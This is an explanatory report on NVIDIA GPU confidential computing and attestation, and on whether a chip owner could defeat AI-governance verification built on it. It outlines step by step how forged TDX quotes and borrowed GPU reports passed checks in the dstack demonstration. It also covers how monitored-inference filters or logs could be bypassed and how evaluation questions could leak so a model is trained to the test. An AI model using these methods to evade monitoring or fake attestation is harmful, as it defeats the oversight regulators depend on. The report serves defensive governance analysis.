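1. The Foundation Security Processor starts from code fixed in the chip, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks it too.
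2. NVIDIA's driver, running in the confidential VM, sends firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature before allowing this firmware to run.
3. The GPU System Processor checks and starts a third processor, SEC2, which verifies signed commands from the VM and wipes GPU memory after use.

These checks stop an owner from installing altered firmware, but an old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid NVIDIA signature, so a verifier needs to know which version is running. The GPU measures its firmware and settings during start-up and derives a second key, the attestation key, from some of those measurements. It certifies the attestation key with the fused key, and signs reports with the attestation key. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the processor that signs, while an NVIDIA presentation names the Foundation Security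 Processor. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which is right, but both processors are inside the GPU, so a verifier's checks are the same either way.

In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks most access from the host. It can set aside about 90% of its memory as a protected region that the host can't read or write directly, and it hides most of its control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to operate the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million register positions on two H100s, as a malicious administrator might. The share that returned data fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. The researchers have asked NVIDIA to explain what those positions contain.

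Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their memory. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so there is no socket for an interposer, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who cut the package open. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with memory outside the package, encrypts data on its way to that memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

### From the first shared key to a running workload

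The driver and the GPU then agree on encryption keys using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same master secret, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public values. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different tasks, such as sending data to the GPU or returning results.

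The GPU keeps its copies of these keys on the chip. The VM's copies are less secure against a physical attacker. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, gets keys from the driver and encrypts data with an ordinary software library, so the keys are in the VM's private memory. Their secrecy there depends on the host's memory encryption.

Verification software inside the VM then checks the GPU. It collects five certificates that link the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root key, using its own copy of the root certificate and asking NVIDIA whether any of the others has been revoked. It then requests a signed report, which has room for 64 measurements and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The software compares the report with signed lists of expected values that NVIDIA publishes for each version.

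If everything matches, the attestation software can set a "GPU-Ready" bit. The driver refuses all work until this bit is set, but a user can also set it by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A running workload therefore does not prove that anyone has checked the GPU's report. A careful customer withholds the key to their model until a service they trust has checked evidence from both the GPU and the CPU.

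The table shows who makes each decision and where the keys are.

| Decision | Who makes it | Keys involved |
|---|---|---|
| Whether firmware may start | Processors on the GPU | NVIDIA keeps the private signing key, and the GPU checks signatures with the public key |
| Whether the GPU is genuine and in the expected state | Verification software in the VM, or a remote service | The identity and attestation keys stay in the GPU |
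| Which keys protect transfers | The driver and the GPU System Processor, jointly | One copy is in the VM's private memory and the other in the GPU |
| Whether the GPU may start work | The user or the attestation software, with the driver enforcing the decision | None |
| Whether to release the customer's secrets | The customer's key server | The customer keeps the model's decryption key until the checks pass |

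In the process Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU proves its identity to the VM but doesn't require the VM to prove that it is confidential. NVIDIA leaves that check to whoever examines the CPU's attestation.

### Staging buffers on Hopper

An ordinary GPU copies data straight out of the CPU's memory. A confidential VM blocks this because it treats attached devices as untrusted, so Hopper uses a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer. To send model weights to the GPU:

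1. Software in the VM encrypts the weights in private memory, using a key it shares with the GPU.
2. It copies the ciphertext into the staging buffer.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that no one has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected memory.

Results return the same way, with the GPU encrypting and the VM decrypting. The host can read the staging buffer, which holds only ciphertext.

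This encryption has the integrity and freshness that server memory encryption lacks. It uses AES-GCM, which produces a tag for detecting changes and takes an extra input, the initialisation vector, that must be different for every message. The VM and the GPU each keep count of their messages and use the count for this input. If an attacker records message 7 and sends it again, the GPU's count has already moved to 8, so the tag check fails. Identical messages also produce different ciphertexts, so an attacker can't build a dictionary like the one in TEE.fail.

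Checking that messages are fresh takes little storage here because they arrive in order, so each end needs only one counter per direction for each channel. Memory can be read in any order, so it would need a separate counter for every 64-byte line, or about 17 billion counters per terabyte. If an interposer dropped a write to the staging buffer, as in DDRop, the GPU would read an old message there and reject it.

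Some information about what the GPU is doing still leaks, but the model and its data do not. Gu and colleagues found that the host could read the headers of the command queues and sometimes infer which type of command the driver had sent. They also timed 4,394 transfers and found that 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than small ones.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's broader goal is that nobody should be able to extract a customer's data or code by fitting an interposer to a PCIe link or a DDR memory module. PCIe is the standard connection between a CPU and devices such as GPUs, and NVIDIA's encryption protects the data crossing it. They rely on the CPU vendors to protect the host's DDR memory, but TEE.fail bypassed that protection two months after the white paper appeared in August 2025.

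### Direct encrypted links on Blackwell

Staging buffers require extra copying, and software on the CPU has to encrypt every transfer. Blackwell GPUs can avoid this by reading and writing a VM's private memory directly, if the CPU and its software support two newer standards, IDE and TDISP. IDE encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware, and TDISP sets the rules for attaching a device to a confidential VM.

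Intel's implementation of TDISP on the CPU is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Each gives a trusted component of the CPU's TEE a part in authenticating the GPU. On Intel machines, the TDX module also controls which private memory a device can reach. As Gu and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. The host asks to attach the GPU to a VM, and the CPU's trusted component contacts a matching security component in the GPU.
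2. The trusted component checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the VM.
3. The VM decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it accepts, the CPU allows the GPU to access that VM's private memory. The IOMMU, a circuit that controls which memory each device can reach, blocks devices that the VM hasn't accepted.

With staging buffers, the driver authenticates the GPU, but the CPU still treats it as an untrusted device. TDX Connect and SEV-TIO give the CPU its own record of which GPU belongs to which VM. AMD says SEV-TIO can securely bind an SEV-SNP guest to any device that supports TDISP.

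An interposer on the host's memory modules would still work, because IDE protects only the link between the CPU and the GPU. When the GPU writes to the VM's private memory, the data travels from the CPU to the memory modules under the host's usual deterministic encryption.

Support for TDX Connect has arrived slowly. When Intel announced hardware support on its Xeon 6 processors, AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025 (*Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*). Intel was still showing TDX Connect as a preview at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026, and in September 2026 it listed a new interface specification for a simplified version. Intel (2025) also issued an advisory about flaws in PCIe link encryption that affect TDX Connect, rating them low in severity.

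Linux 6.19 added link encryption for AMD's SEV-TIO but only a skeleton of the code for attaching a device to a guest (Linux kernel, *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*). In February 2026, Kardashevskiy of AMD submitted code for the second of four planned phases (*PCI/TSM*, 2026). The third phase adds direct access to private memory, and the fourth adds device attestation. A governance scheme designed around current servers should therefore assume that those servers use staging buffers.

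### Using several GPUs at once

Training a large AI model takes many GPUs, so a scheme limited to one GPU per VM would miss most of the work that governments care about. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list a mode called Protected PCIe, in which eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches connecting them belong to one confidential VM. In the same notes, NVIDIA describes the one-GPU limit for Blackwell as temporary. Gu and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that NVIDIA's software supported only one GPU per VM, and some governance papers were still repeating this in 2026, when it was out of date.

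NVIDIA has since removed that limit. Its *Supported Platforms* page lists multi-GPU use on the B200, and the company says both the B200 and the newer B300 support up to eight GPUs with encryption on NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user confirms running eight-GPU B200 systems with full NVLink encryption.

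| Configuration | GPUs in one confidential VM | Data between CPU and GPU | Data between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard mode | 1 | Encrypted | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in Protected PCIe to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who could intercept traffic at the switches might read or change data passing between GPUs. The unencrypted links give an owner with physical access another possible target, although tapping such fast connections may be much harder than fitting a memory interposer. Blackwell avoids this trade-off because its NVLink has built-in encryption circuits.

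Confidential computing slows Blackwell GPUs only slightly. In NVIDIA's tests of a large language model on B300 hardware, turning it on reduced output per GPU by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. A regulator could reasonably ask companies to accept a loss of that size.

The host CPUs are a bigger problem. NVIDIA supports two AMD processor families, Milan and Genoa, and two Intel families, Emerald Rapids (fifth-generation Xeon) and Granite Rapids (part of Xeon 6). All four use deterministic memory encryption without freshness, and Milan is also exposed to Battering RAM and to forged attestation reports. Even if NVIDIA encrypts every connection between its GPUs, they still depend on a host with these weaknesses.

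### Rubin and its host processors

Some systems on NVIDIA's newest platform use NVIDIA's own Vera CPU as the host. One is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, which NVIDIA describes as being in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the rack as one security domain that includes the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

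NVIDIA's Vera CPU protects VMs with CCA, Arm's equivalent of TDX and SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that Vera's version supports assigning devices to protected VMs, and that Grace, NVIDIA's previous CPU, had no CCA. Racks that pair Blackwell GPUs with Grace therefore lack this protection on the host, so the B200 results above don't apply to them. Linux support for CCA was still under development when the review *Nvidia Vera CPU Benchmarks* appeared.

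Vera removes the dependence on Intel's and AMD's attestation keys but doesn't necessarily solve the memory problem. CCA specifies how the processor isolates VMs and leaves much of the memory encryption's design to the chipmaker. A verifier can't tell from the CCA name alone whether the encryption is deterministic or whether it can detect old data. BadRAM counts Arm among the companies that have abandoned strong cryptographic protection for memory, so a verifier should not assume that Vera has it.

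Vera's memory is also physically accessible. It uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type, on modules that NVIDIA describes as "detachable, field-replaceable". An attacker might be able to fit an interposer at the module's connector. The interposers described so far were built for DDR4 or DDR5, so an attacker would have to design a new one for these modules.

Some Rubin systems still use Intel host processors. Intel (2026) announced that the DGX Rubin NVL8 uses Xeon 6 processors, with TDX protecting the VM and an "Encrypted Bounce Buffer" carrying data to the GPUs. Intel's notice on TEE.fail lists Xeon 6 among the affected processors. A verifier therefore can't tell whether the host is exposed to a published attack if they know only that a company uses Rubin GPUs.

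### What a GPU report proves

A valid GPU report shows that NVIDIA made the device, that its firmware matches values NVIDIA has approved, and which mode it was in when it signed the report. The mode matters because NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps encryption on but allows access to performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. GPUs in this mode fail attestation. The report's signature depends on keys inside the GPU, so breaking the host's memory encryption does not let an attacker forge it.

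The GPU's report measures its firmware and settings but not the program it is running, so a GPU training a banned model could produce the same report as one answering customers' questions. A verifier has to learn about the program from the host's attestation, which measures the software that starts in the confidential VM and sends the GPU its work.

The GPU's attestation report also doesn't establish which VM is using the GPU. NVIDIA's remote attestation service can check GPU and CPU evidence together, but two genuine reports don't by themselves prove that the GPU and the VM are connected, so an attacker could relay a report from a GPU elsewhere. The report doesn't establish the GPU's location either, because the chip identified by its certificate would sign the same measurements in a declared data centre or at a site unknown to the verifier.

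## What a compromised host does to evidence about the GPU

A verifier checking work on an NVIDIA GPU has to examine both the GPU's report and the host's attestation. In the TEE.fail study, Chuang and colleagues passed both checks while running the work without protection. They forged the host's attestation and used a GPU report from another computer.

### The dstack demonstration

The researchers tested dstack, software from Phala Network that lets developers run packaged applications inside TDX virtual machines with few changes to their code. They had already extracted a provisioning certification key (PCK) from an Intel server, so they could sign a quote describing any virtual machine. That broke TDX's guarantees for every application using dstack. But an application that uses a GPU must also present a report signed by NVIDIA hardware, and an Intel key can't sign that report.

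The researchers got around this by using an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. In outline, an operator can do this as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random number and asks for evidence about the virtual machine and its GPU.
2. The operator writes a TDX quote with that number and the expected measurement, and signs it using the stolen PCK's authority.
3. The operator passes the number to a genuine GPU on another machine, which returns a signed report containing it.
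4. The verifier checks the quote against Intel's certificates and the report against NVIDIA's, and accepts both.
5. The operator runs the application on an unprotected machine and can read or change anything in it.

Chuang and colleagues broke two applications this way. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, where people write and run code, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE, so anyone who trusted the result would have exposed their code or prompts to the operator.

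### Why both checks passed

The attack did not break any NVIDIA component. The GPU on the other computer signed a true report about itself. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, describes how the GPU includes the verifier's random number in its report and signs the result with its attestation key. The number stops an operator from reusing an old report, but the GPU signs the number no matter which computer passes it on. The operator still needs live access to a genuine GPU, and renting one from a cloud company would presumably be enough.

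As Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU's report does not identify a CPU or a particular virtual machine. A verifier normally infers the connection between the GPU and the virtual machine from the virtual machine's software, which requests the report from the GPU it is using. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential applications across a cluster of servers, calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor". In the dstack demonstration, the virtual machine that should have established this connection was fictitious.

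*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues, who modified NVIDIA's driver to observe it, found that the driver and an H100 agree on their keys during start-up, before the verification software checks the report. Their account is more convincing for Hopper because they observed the process directly. Withholding the keys until validation wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the forged quote would have validated.

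### Three ways the evidence can fail

An operator can also attach a real GPU to a genuine virtual machine whose memory the operator can read, or to a virtual machine running different software from what its measurement indicates. The table compares these two cases with a fabricated host.

| | Invented host, borrowed GPU report | Real GPU, exposed virtual machine | Real GPU, false measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
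| What the verifier sees | A valid quote and a valid GPU report | A valid quote and a valid GPU report | A valid quote and a valid GPU report |
| What is false | The virtual machine doesn't exist, and the GPU is somewhere else | Nothing in either report, but the operator can read the virtual machine's secrets | The virtual machine is running other software |
| Attack on Intel | TEE.fail, using a stolen PCK | DDRop's debug-mode switch, in the default integrity mode; TEE.fail for some keys | DDRop, in both integrity modes |
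| Attack on AMD | Extraction of the root seed on Milan; Mior | TEE.fail for some keys; Mior | BadRAM before AMD's fix; Battering RAM on DDR4; Mior |
| Demonstrated on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrated with GPU evidence | Yes, on Intel | No, inferred | No, inferred |

**An invented host.** An Intel host is easier to invent than an AMD one because TEE.fail didn't obtain AMD's attestation key. An owner with Milan's root seed could sign AMD reports on any computer. XCA's Mior forges valid AMD reports using only software, but it has to run on a real AMD machine. Either method should work with a borrowed GPU report, since the NVIDIA part of the deception is the same.

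A verifier can make borrowing harder by recording the identity in each GPU's certificate, so that it can notice when reports for hundreds of servers come from the same GPU. But a company that owns hundreds of GPUs has less need to borrow, because it could pair each GPU's genuine report with a forged quote. The company would have to run its GPUs from a confidential VM, because NVIDIA's confidential mode requires one on the host, but the forged quote would hide which software the VM was running. Nobody has demonstrated this variant.

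If the virtual machine is exposed, everything in both reports is still true, but the verifier is wrong to assume that nobody outside the virtual machine can read its data or send commands to the GPU.

The session keys are the weak point because the virtual machine keeps its copies in private memory. On an Intel server in the default integrity mode, DDRop lets the hypervisor copy that memory in plaintext. The copy would probably include the keys, and the operator could use them to decrypt the model weights, prompts and results passing through the staging buffer.

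The operator might also be able to send commands to the GPU, because anyone with the keys that protect the virtual machine's messages could forge messages the GPU accepts. A forged message has to use the next number in its channel's sequence. The real driver's next message would then use the same number and fail, unless the operator permanently paused the virtual machine or took over the channel.

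TEE.fail offers a less direct route, because session keys are random values that an observer can't look up in a dictionary of ciphertexts. The Diffie-Hellman exchange that produces them could be a better target. Chuang and colleagues recovered a private key used for this kind of exchange from Secret Network's enclave. If the same method worked on NVIDIA's driver, an attacker could calculate the master secret and derive every session key from it. Neither TEE.fail nor DDRop reports taking keys from a GPU session.

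On AMD, an attacker may not need an interposer to watch the ciphertext. Wilke notes that SEV-SNP stops software from writing the ciphertext but not from reading it. The AMD hosts that NVIDIA supports, Milan and Genoa, are older than the Zen 5 chips that have Ciphertext Hiding. Mior also lets a malicious hypervisor change the virtual machine's memory.

This exposure matters most to a customer who has put a private model or data on someone else's server. A company being inspected already has its own model and data, but it would gain from the attack if the virtual machine held the regulator's signing key, or if forged commands let it run work on the GPU that the approved software never submitted.

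De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to forge a measurement, an attack that suits a cheating company better. The company attaches its own GPU to a virtual machine that runs software of its choice but passes attestation as the approved one. The CPU and GPU identifiers are correct and both chips are where the company claims, but the company can run any workload on the GPU.

The researchers didn't attach a GPU, but one would probably work with their rogue virtual machine, because the machine is a working trust domain and the start-up process that Gu and colleagues describe doesn't have the GPU check the host's measurement. Battering RAM forges the measurement on a fully patched AMD Milan server with DDR4 memory. No published memory-bus attack has done so on a Genoa server with AMD's BadRAM fix installed.

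### Binding the GPU's report to the virtual machine

An obvious repair is to make the CPU sign for the GPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this. The virtual machine combines the NVIDIA report with details of the server and places them in the user-data field of its TDX quote, a design the paper calls "unified attestation". That field has only 64 bytes, so in practice it would have to hold a hash:

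user data = hash(GPU report, server details)

The verifier receives the GPU report separately, computes the same hash, and compares it with the one in the quote.

Suppose server A runs the approved software in a genuine confidential VM, and its owner wants to present a GPU report from server B. The approved software puts only its own GPU's report into the hash. If the owner substitutes B's report, the hashes no longer match, and the owner can't change the hash without invalidating the quote's signature. This defeats what *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls a proxy attack, in which an operator combines valid attestations from different machines.

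Binding works only if the quote is genuine and the approved software filled in the user data field. An operator with a stolen PCK can write the whole quote, including that field. The operator can borrow a GPU report, calculate its hash and put the hash in the quote, so binding alone would not have stopped the dstack attack.

The binding between the CPU and GPU reports also fails when the measurement of the virtual machine is false. The CPU signs the user data without checking what it means, so a virtual machine running the owner's software can supply the hash of any GPU report, whether from its own GPU or from another machine. If the virtual machine is genuine but its memory is exposed, the binding is correct but the operator can still read the keys.

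Reversing the arrangement doesn't help. A virtual machine could put a hash of its public key in the random number it sends to the GPU, so that NVIDIA's signature covers the key. But the GPU signs any number it receives, so an attacker could do the same with a public key for an invented virtual machine.

A stricter verifier might send an inspector to record which CPU and GPUs are in each server. This would expose a report from a GPU elsewhere, even if a forged quote accompanied it. But the owner could extract the PCK from the recorded CPU and use it to forge quotes to accompany genuine reports from the recorded GPUs, so every identifier would match the inspector's list. TDX Connect and SEV-TIO let the CPU identify the attached GPU more reliably, but a remote verifier still depends on the host's attestation for that information.

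The decentralised system also requires later requests from a virtual machine to come from the same internet address. Its designers added this rule to make it harder to copy the encrypted disk to another site or replay an attestation from there. An owner who runs the false machine on the same network can keep the address.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Even genuine evidence can come from a machine other than the one the verifier meant to contact. Many confidential computing systems use attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In ordinary TLS, a server proves its identity with a certificate tied to a long-term key. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines designs, including one from Intel, that send attestation evidence in place of that certificate, so the client learns what software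 the server is running but not whose server it is.

Their formal analysis found that an attacker can divert such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who compromises one TEE could therefore target every attested TLS connection to that software.

Diversion could mislead a regulator without any memory-bus attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers that should all be running the same monitoring program. It could run the program on one server and send every query there. The quote and the GPU report bound to it would both be genuine. To catch this, the regulator would have to check the chip identifiers as well as the software, but it couldn't do so if the company used AMD's alternative signing key, which leaves the identifier out.

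*TEE Anchor* treats diversion as a threat only when the connection ends at a machine that someone could physically attack. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to keep data secret, but a regulator asking about a particular server gets the wrong answer if the connection ends at a different one, even if that server is secure.

In a related attack, called a relay, the client accepts evidence from a genuine machine while talking to the attacker's. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. These included the client's random number, the server's public key, and combinations of the two. All seven failed when the researchers analysed them with ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on cryptographic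 protocols.

The relay uses a temporary private key that has leaked from the virtual machine. TEE.fail's method could supply such a key, but the draft stresses that the attack doesn't need physical access, since faulty software or poor random numbers can also expose keys. This may explain why the draft disagrees with *TEE Anchor*, which regards evidence tied to the server's certificate as robust. Tying evidence to a key shows which key the virtual machine chose, but it offers little protection once someone else has a copy of that key.

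*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes diversion and relay as two ways to get a client to send its secret to a receiver the attacker can read, while a genuine service does the expected computation. The client gets a correct answer and no sign that anything is wrong.

These attacks affect real products. The relay flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues consider Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp. Another vendor, Privasys, moved to a different design in September 2026.

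That design performs attestation after the handshake, when the evidence can include a value derived from the connection's shared secret. Suppose an attacker sits between a client and a genuine virtual machine, with a separate connection to each. The two connections have different secrets, so evidence made for one doesn't match the other, and the client rejects it. This is a good fix for the protocol, but it assumes the host isn't compromised. An operator who can forge a quote can include the right value in it, and one who can read the virtual machine's memory can copy the connection's keys after the check.

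### What still holds on the GPU

None of these attacks exposes the GPU's device key, which is fused into the chip and never enters the host's memory. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to borrow a genuine report instead of forging one. The checks on NVIDIA's firmware also still work, because the GPU runs them itself.

An interposer on the host's memory modules also can't reach data already in the GPU's memory, even on the H100, which doesn't encrypt that data. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 adds encryption, though its authors couldn't test a B100 in confidential mode. An owner can't recover leftover data by moving the GPU to another virtual machine, because the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before making that memory accessible again.

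This last protection depends partly on the host. NVIDIA's driver reads GPU memory by sending an encrypted command, and the GPU encrypts the requested data and copies it to the staging buffer. Someone who stole the right session keys might be able to send that command and decrypt the data. With a false measurement, the owner wouldn't need to steal the keys, because the owner's software would be running the driver.

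A verifier who distrusts the host can still use GPU reports to count GPUs. A thousand reports with different identities would show that a company had access to a thousand genuine GPUs, but not what they were computing.

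## Whether a chip owner could defeat governance built on this evidence

It would help a regulator to know how many genuine GPUs a company has, but most governance proposals also depend on knowing what the GPUs are doing. Researchers have proposed signed reports of which workloads ran, inference (running a trained model) that passes through monitoring software, and tests of a model that stays secret. They have also proposed meters that count a chip's operations, and chips that slow down or stop without a licence. Some of these proposals rely on the host, where an owner with a memory-bus device can falsify the evidence. Others could rely on the accelerator alone, which no published memory-bus attack reaches.

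### The owner as the attacker

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that work on chip security has mostly focused on protecting users. A governance scheme has to treat the user as a possible attacker, and they say that current TEEs offer too little physical security for that.

An intruder in a cloud data centre has to get past the guards, work quickly, take over the system software and hope that nobody opens the server. The owner's staff already control the building and the software, and they can repeat an attack as often as they need. An intruder is also after a customer's secrets, and that customer may notice and complain. When an owner falsifies evidence about its own servers, the only victim is the verifier, who is off site.

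The owner's main risk is discovery. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a classification that separates attackers who spend little and greatly fear exposure, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care who finds out. A company with a regulator and employees who might talk probably has a lot to fear from exposure, while a state that is ready to abandon a treaty may have very little.

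Cheap interposers matter most for cautious attackers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects commercial companies to rely mostly on software tricks and treats physical attacks as realistic only for better-resourced groups. That ranking made sense when tapping a memory bus was expensive, but it is hard to defend now that a hobbyist can do it. Ansari also argues that physical attacks by states don't scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would cost too much. That holds for cutting into a chip with an ion beam, but not for an interposer, which someone can fit in minutes without touching the processor.

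### Which claims depend on the host

The table shows where each proposal gets its evidence. The metering and licensing entries for the accelerator describe chips that don't exist yet.

| Proposal | Claims that rest on the host | Claims that can rest on the accelerator alone | What fails if the owner controls the memory bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload reports | Which program, model and data the GPU worked on | The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | The description of the work |
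| Monitored inference | Every request went through the filter and the log | The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | The monitoring, and possibly users' privacy |
| Confidential evaluations | The right model took the test, the score is true and the questions stayed secret | The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | The score and the secrecy of the questions |
| Compute metering | Readings that host software collects | Readings that the chip counts and signs itself | Only the readings collected by the host |
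| Operating licences | Any condition about the software on the host | The limit on how much work the chip does | Only the conditions about software |

### Reports of which workloads ran

In the most ambitious schemes, a company declares every AI job its chips run, much as states declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of declaring that a server used model M on data X to produce output Y at a stated time. The company sends hashes instead of the model and data so that it can keep both secret. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to restrict AI development. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, includes attested logs of training runs and a cap on computing for unattested jobs among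 possible safeguards.

Almost everything in such a declaration depends on the host's attestation, so an owner who can falsify that attestation can produce a valid declaration for a job that never ran.

The verifier can make this harder by rerunning some declared jobs, chosen at random. If model M doesn't produce Y from X, the declaration was false, even if its signature is valid. To pass these checks, the owner has to do the declared work somewhere, which uses computing power. But machine-learning calculations can be hard to repeat exactly, so the verifier may have to tolerate small differences. Gloria Z suggests rerunning the jobs in confidential VMs, but if these are on the owner's servers, the check has the same weakness as the original report.

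*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes running the check in a separate, neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. The inspected party's own data centre first sends cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. The party later submits the real data to the neutral data centre, where software checks that the data matches the commitments and that the work followed the rules.

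Harack and colleagues also assume that both sides have inspected all the hardware, including everything in the inspected party's data centre, and keep watching it. Their design therefore resists memory-bus attacks by assuming that the owner has no unsupervised access. Without the inspections, a commitment made through confidential computing is only as reliable as the host that produced it. They describe a second method in which separate network hardware makes the commitments. It wouldn't depend on the host's memory encryption, but it needs more development.

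A workload report can therefore support a claim about a company's own servers if someone else controls access to them. If the company alone controls access, the report is only the company's own claim, and the verifier has to test it by other means.

### Inference that passes through a monitor

Companies already run AI services inside confidential VMs to keep customers' conversations private. Gloria Z discusses systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, and proposes adding governance rules to the same kind of software. Safety classifiers would check every request, and the software would log how much computing it used. A second private system would review anything suspicious. An auditor could check the attestation just as a customer's app does, without reading anyone's messages.

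The filter and the log are part of the host's software, and the GPU's report doesn't cover either. With a false measurement, the owner could make it appear to the auditor that customers were using the approved software when they were using a version without the filter. An owner who could read the VM's memory could also read customers' messages, so the same kind of attack threatens both the monitoring and customers' privacy.

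The owner might not need an interposer. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits, in its review of WhatsApp's design, heavily emphasized settings that affect the software but that the measurement leaves out. If one of these settings could switch off a filter, the attestation would be genuine even with the filter off. A hypervisor can also start a second VM with no monitor, and attestation of the first VM would not reveal it.

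*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. These ratings are mainly one person's judgement, although a second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Ansari concludes that this readiness holds only if the deployer, the company running the model, cooperates and the users have low or medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer.

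Monitored inference can therefore help a company stop its customers from misusing a model. It gives little assurance to a regulator who suspects the company itself, unless someone outside the company controls access to the hosts and the measurement covers every setting that matters.

### Tests of a secret model

A regulator may want to test a company's model without getting a copy of it or showing the company the questions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest running the test inside a TEE, so that the regulator never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the company can't prepare the model for the test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites earlier projects that used TEEs to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety scores. It describes them as needing far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography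 to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

A chip owner could defeat a regulator's model evaluation by faking the score, but reading the questions might be more useful. On their way to the GPU, the questions pass through the host's memory, where DDRop or TEE.fail might expose them, although nobody has demonstrated this on a model evaluation. An owner who obtained the questions could train its next model to answer them well, and the regulator might not realise until the model behaved badly in use. The regulator would also have to write a new test after a leak.

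If the test runs on the regulator's server instead, the regulator's staff could fit an interposer and try to read the company's weights. Whoever has sole control of the host can threaten the other side's secrets, which is a good argument for the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The evaluation is sound if neither side can reach the host unsupervised. If it runs on the company's own server, the regulator has to assume that the company may have read the questions and written the score itself.

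### Counting a chip's operations

GPUs already count operations and memory transfers, mainly for debugging and performance tuning. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that privileged host software can reset, forge or suppress these counts. An owner can therefore falsify them without an interposer. Collecting the counts inside a confidential VM might prevent interference from software elsewhere on the host, but a memory-bus attack would give the owner control again.

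A meter built into the chip could avoid this dependence by counting the chip's operations and signing the total with a key that never leaves the chip. The host would only pass the message on, so the owner could withhold a reading but not change it, and the regulator could treat a missing reading as a warning. The count also has to survive a power cut, or the owner could reset it by switching the chip off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a final save if the power fails.

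Ansari's hardware taxonomy places on-chip metering at the research stage. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have metering.

Even a perfect meter would show only how much work a chip did. Suppose the meters in a data centre add up to 10^24 operations and the company has declared jobs totalling 9 × 10^23. The regulator knows that a tenth of the work is undeclared. But if the company has declared invented jobs to cover the difference, the totals match and the regulator has to go back to checking workload reports.

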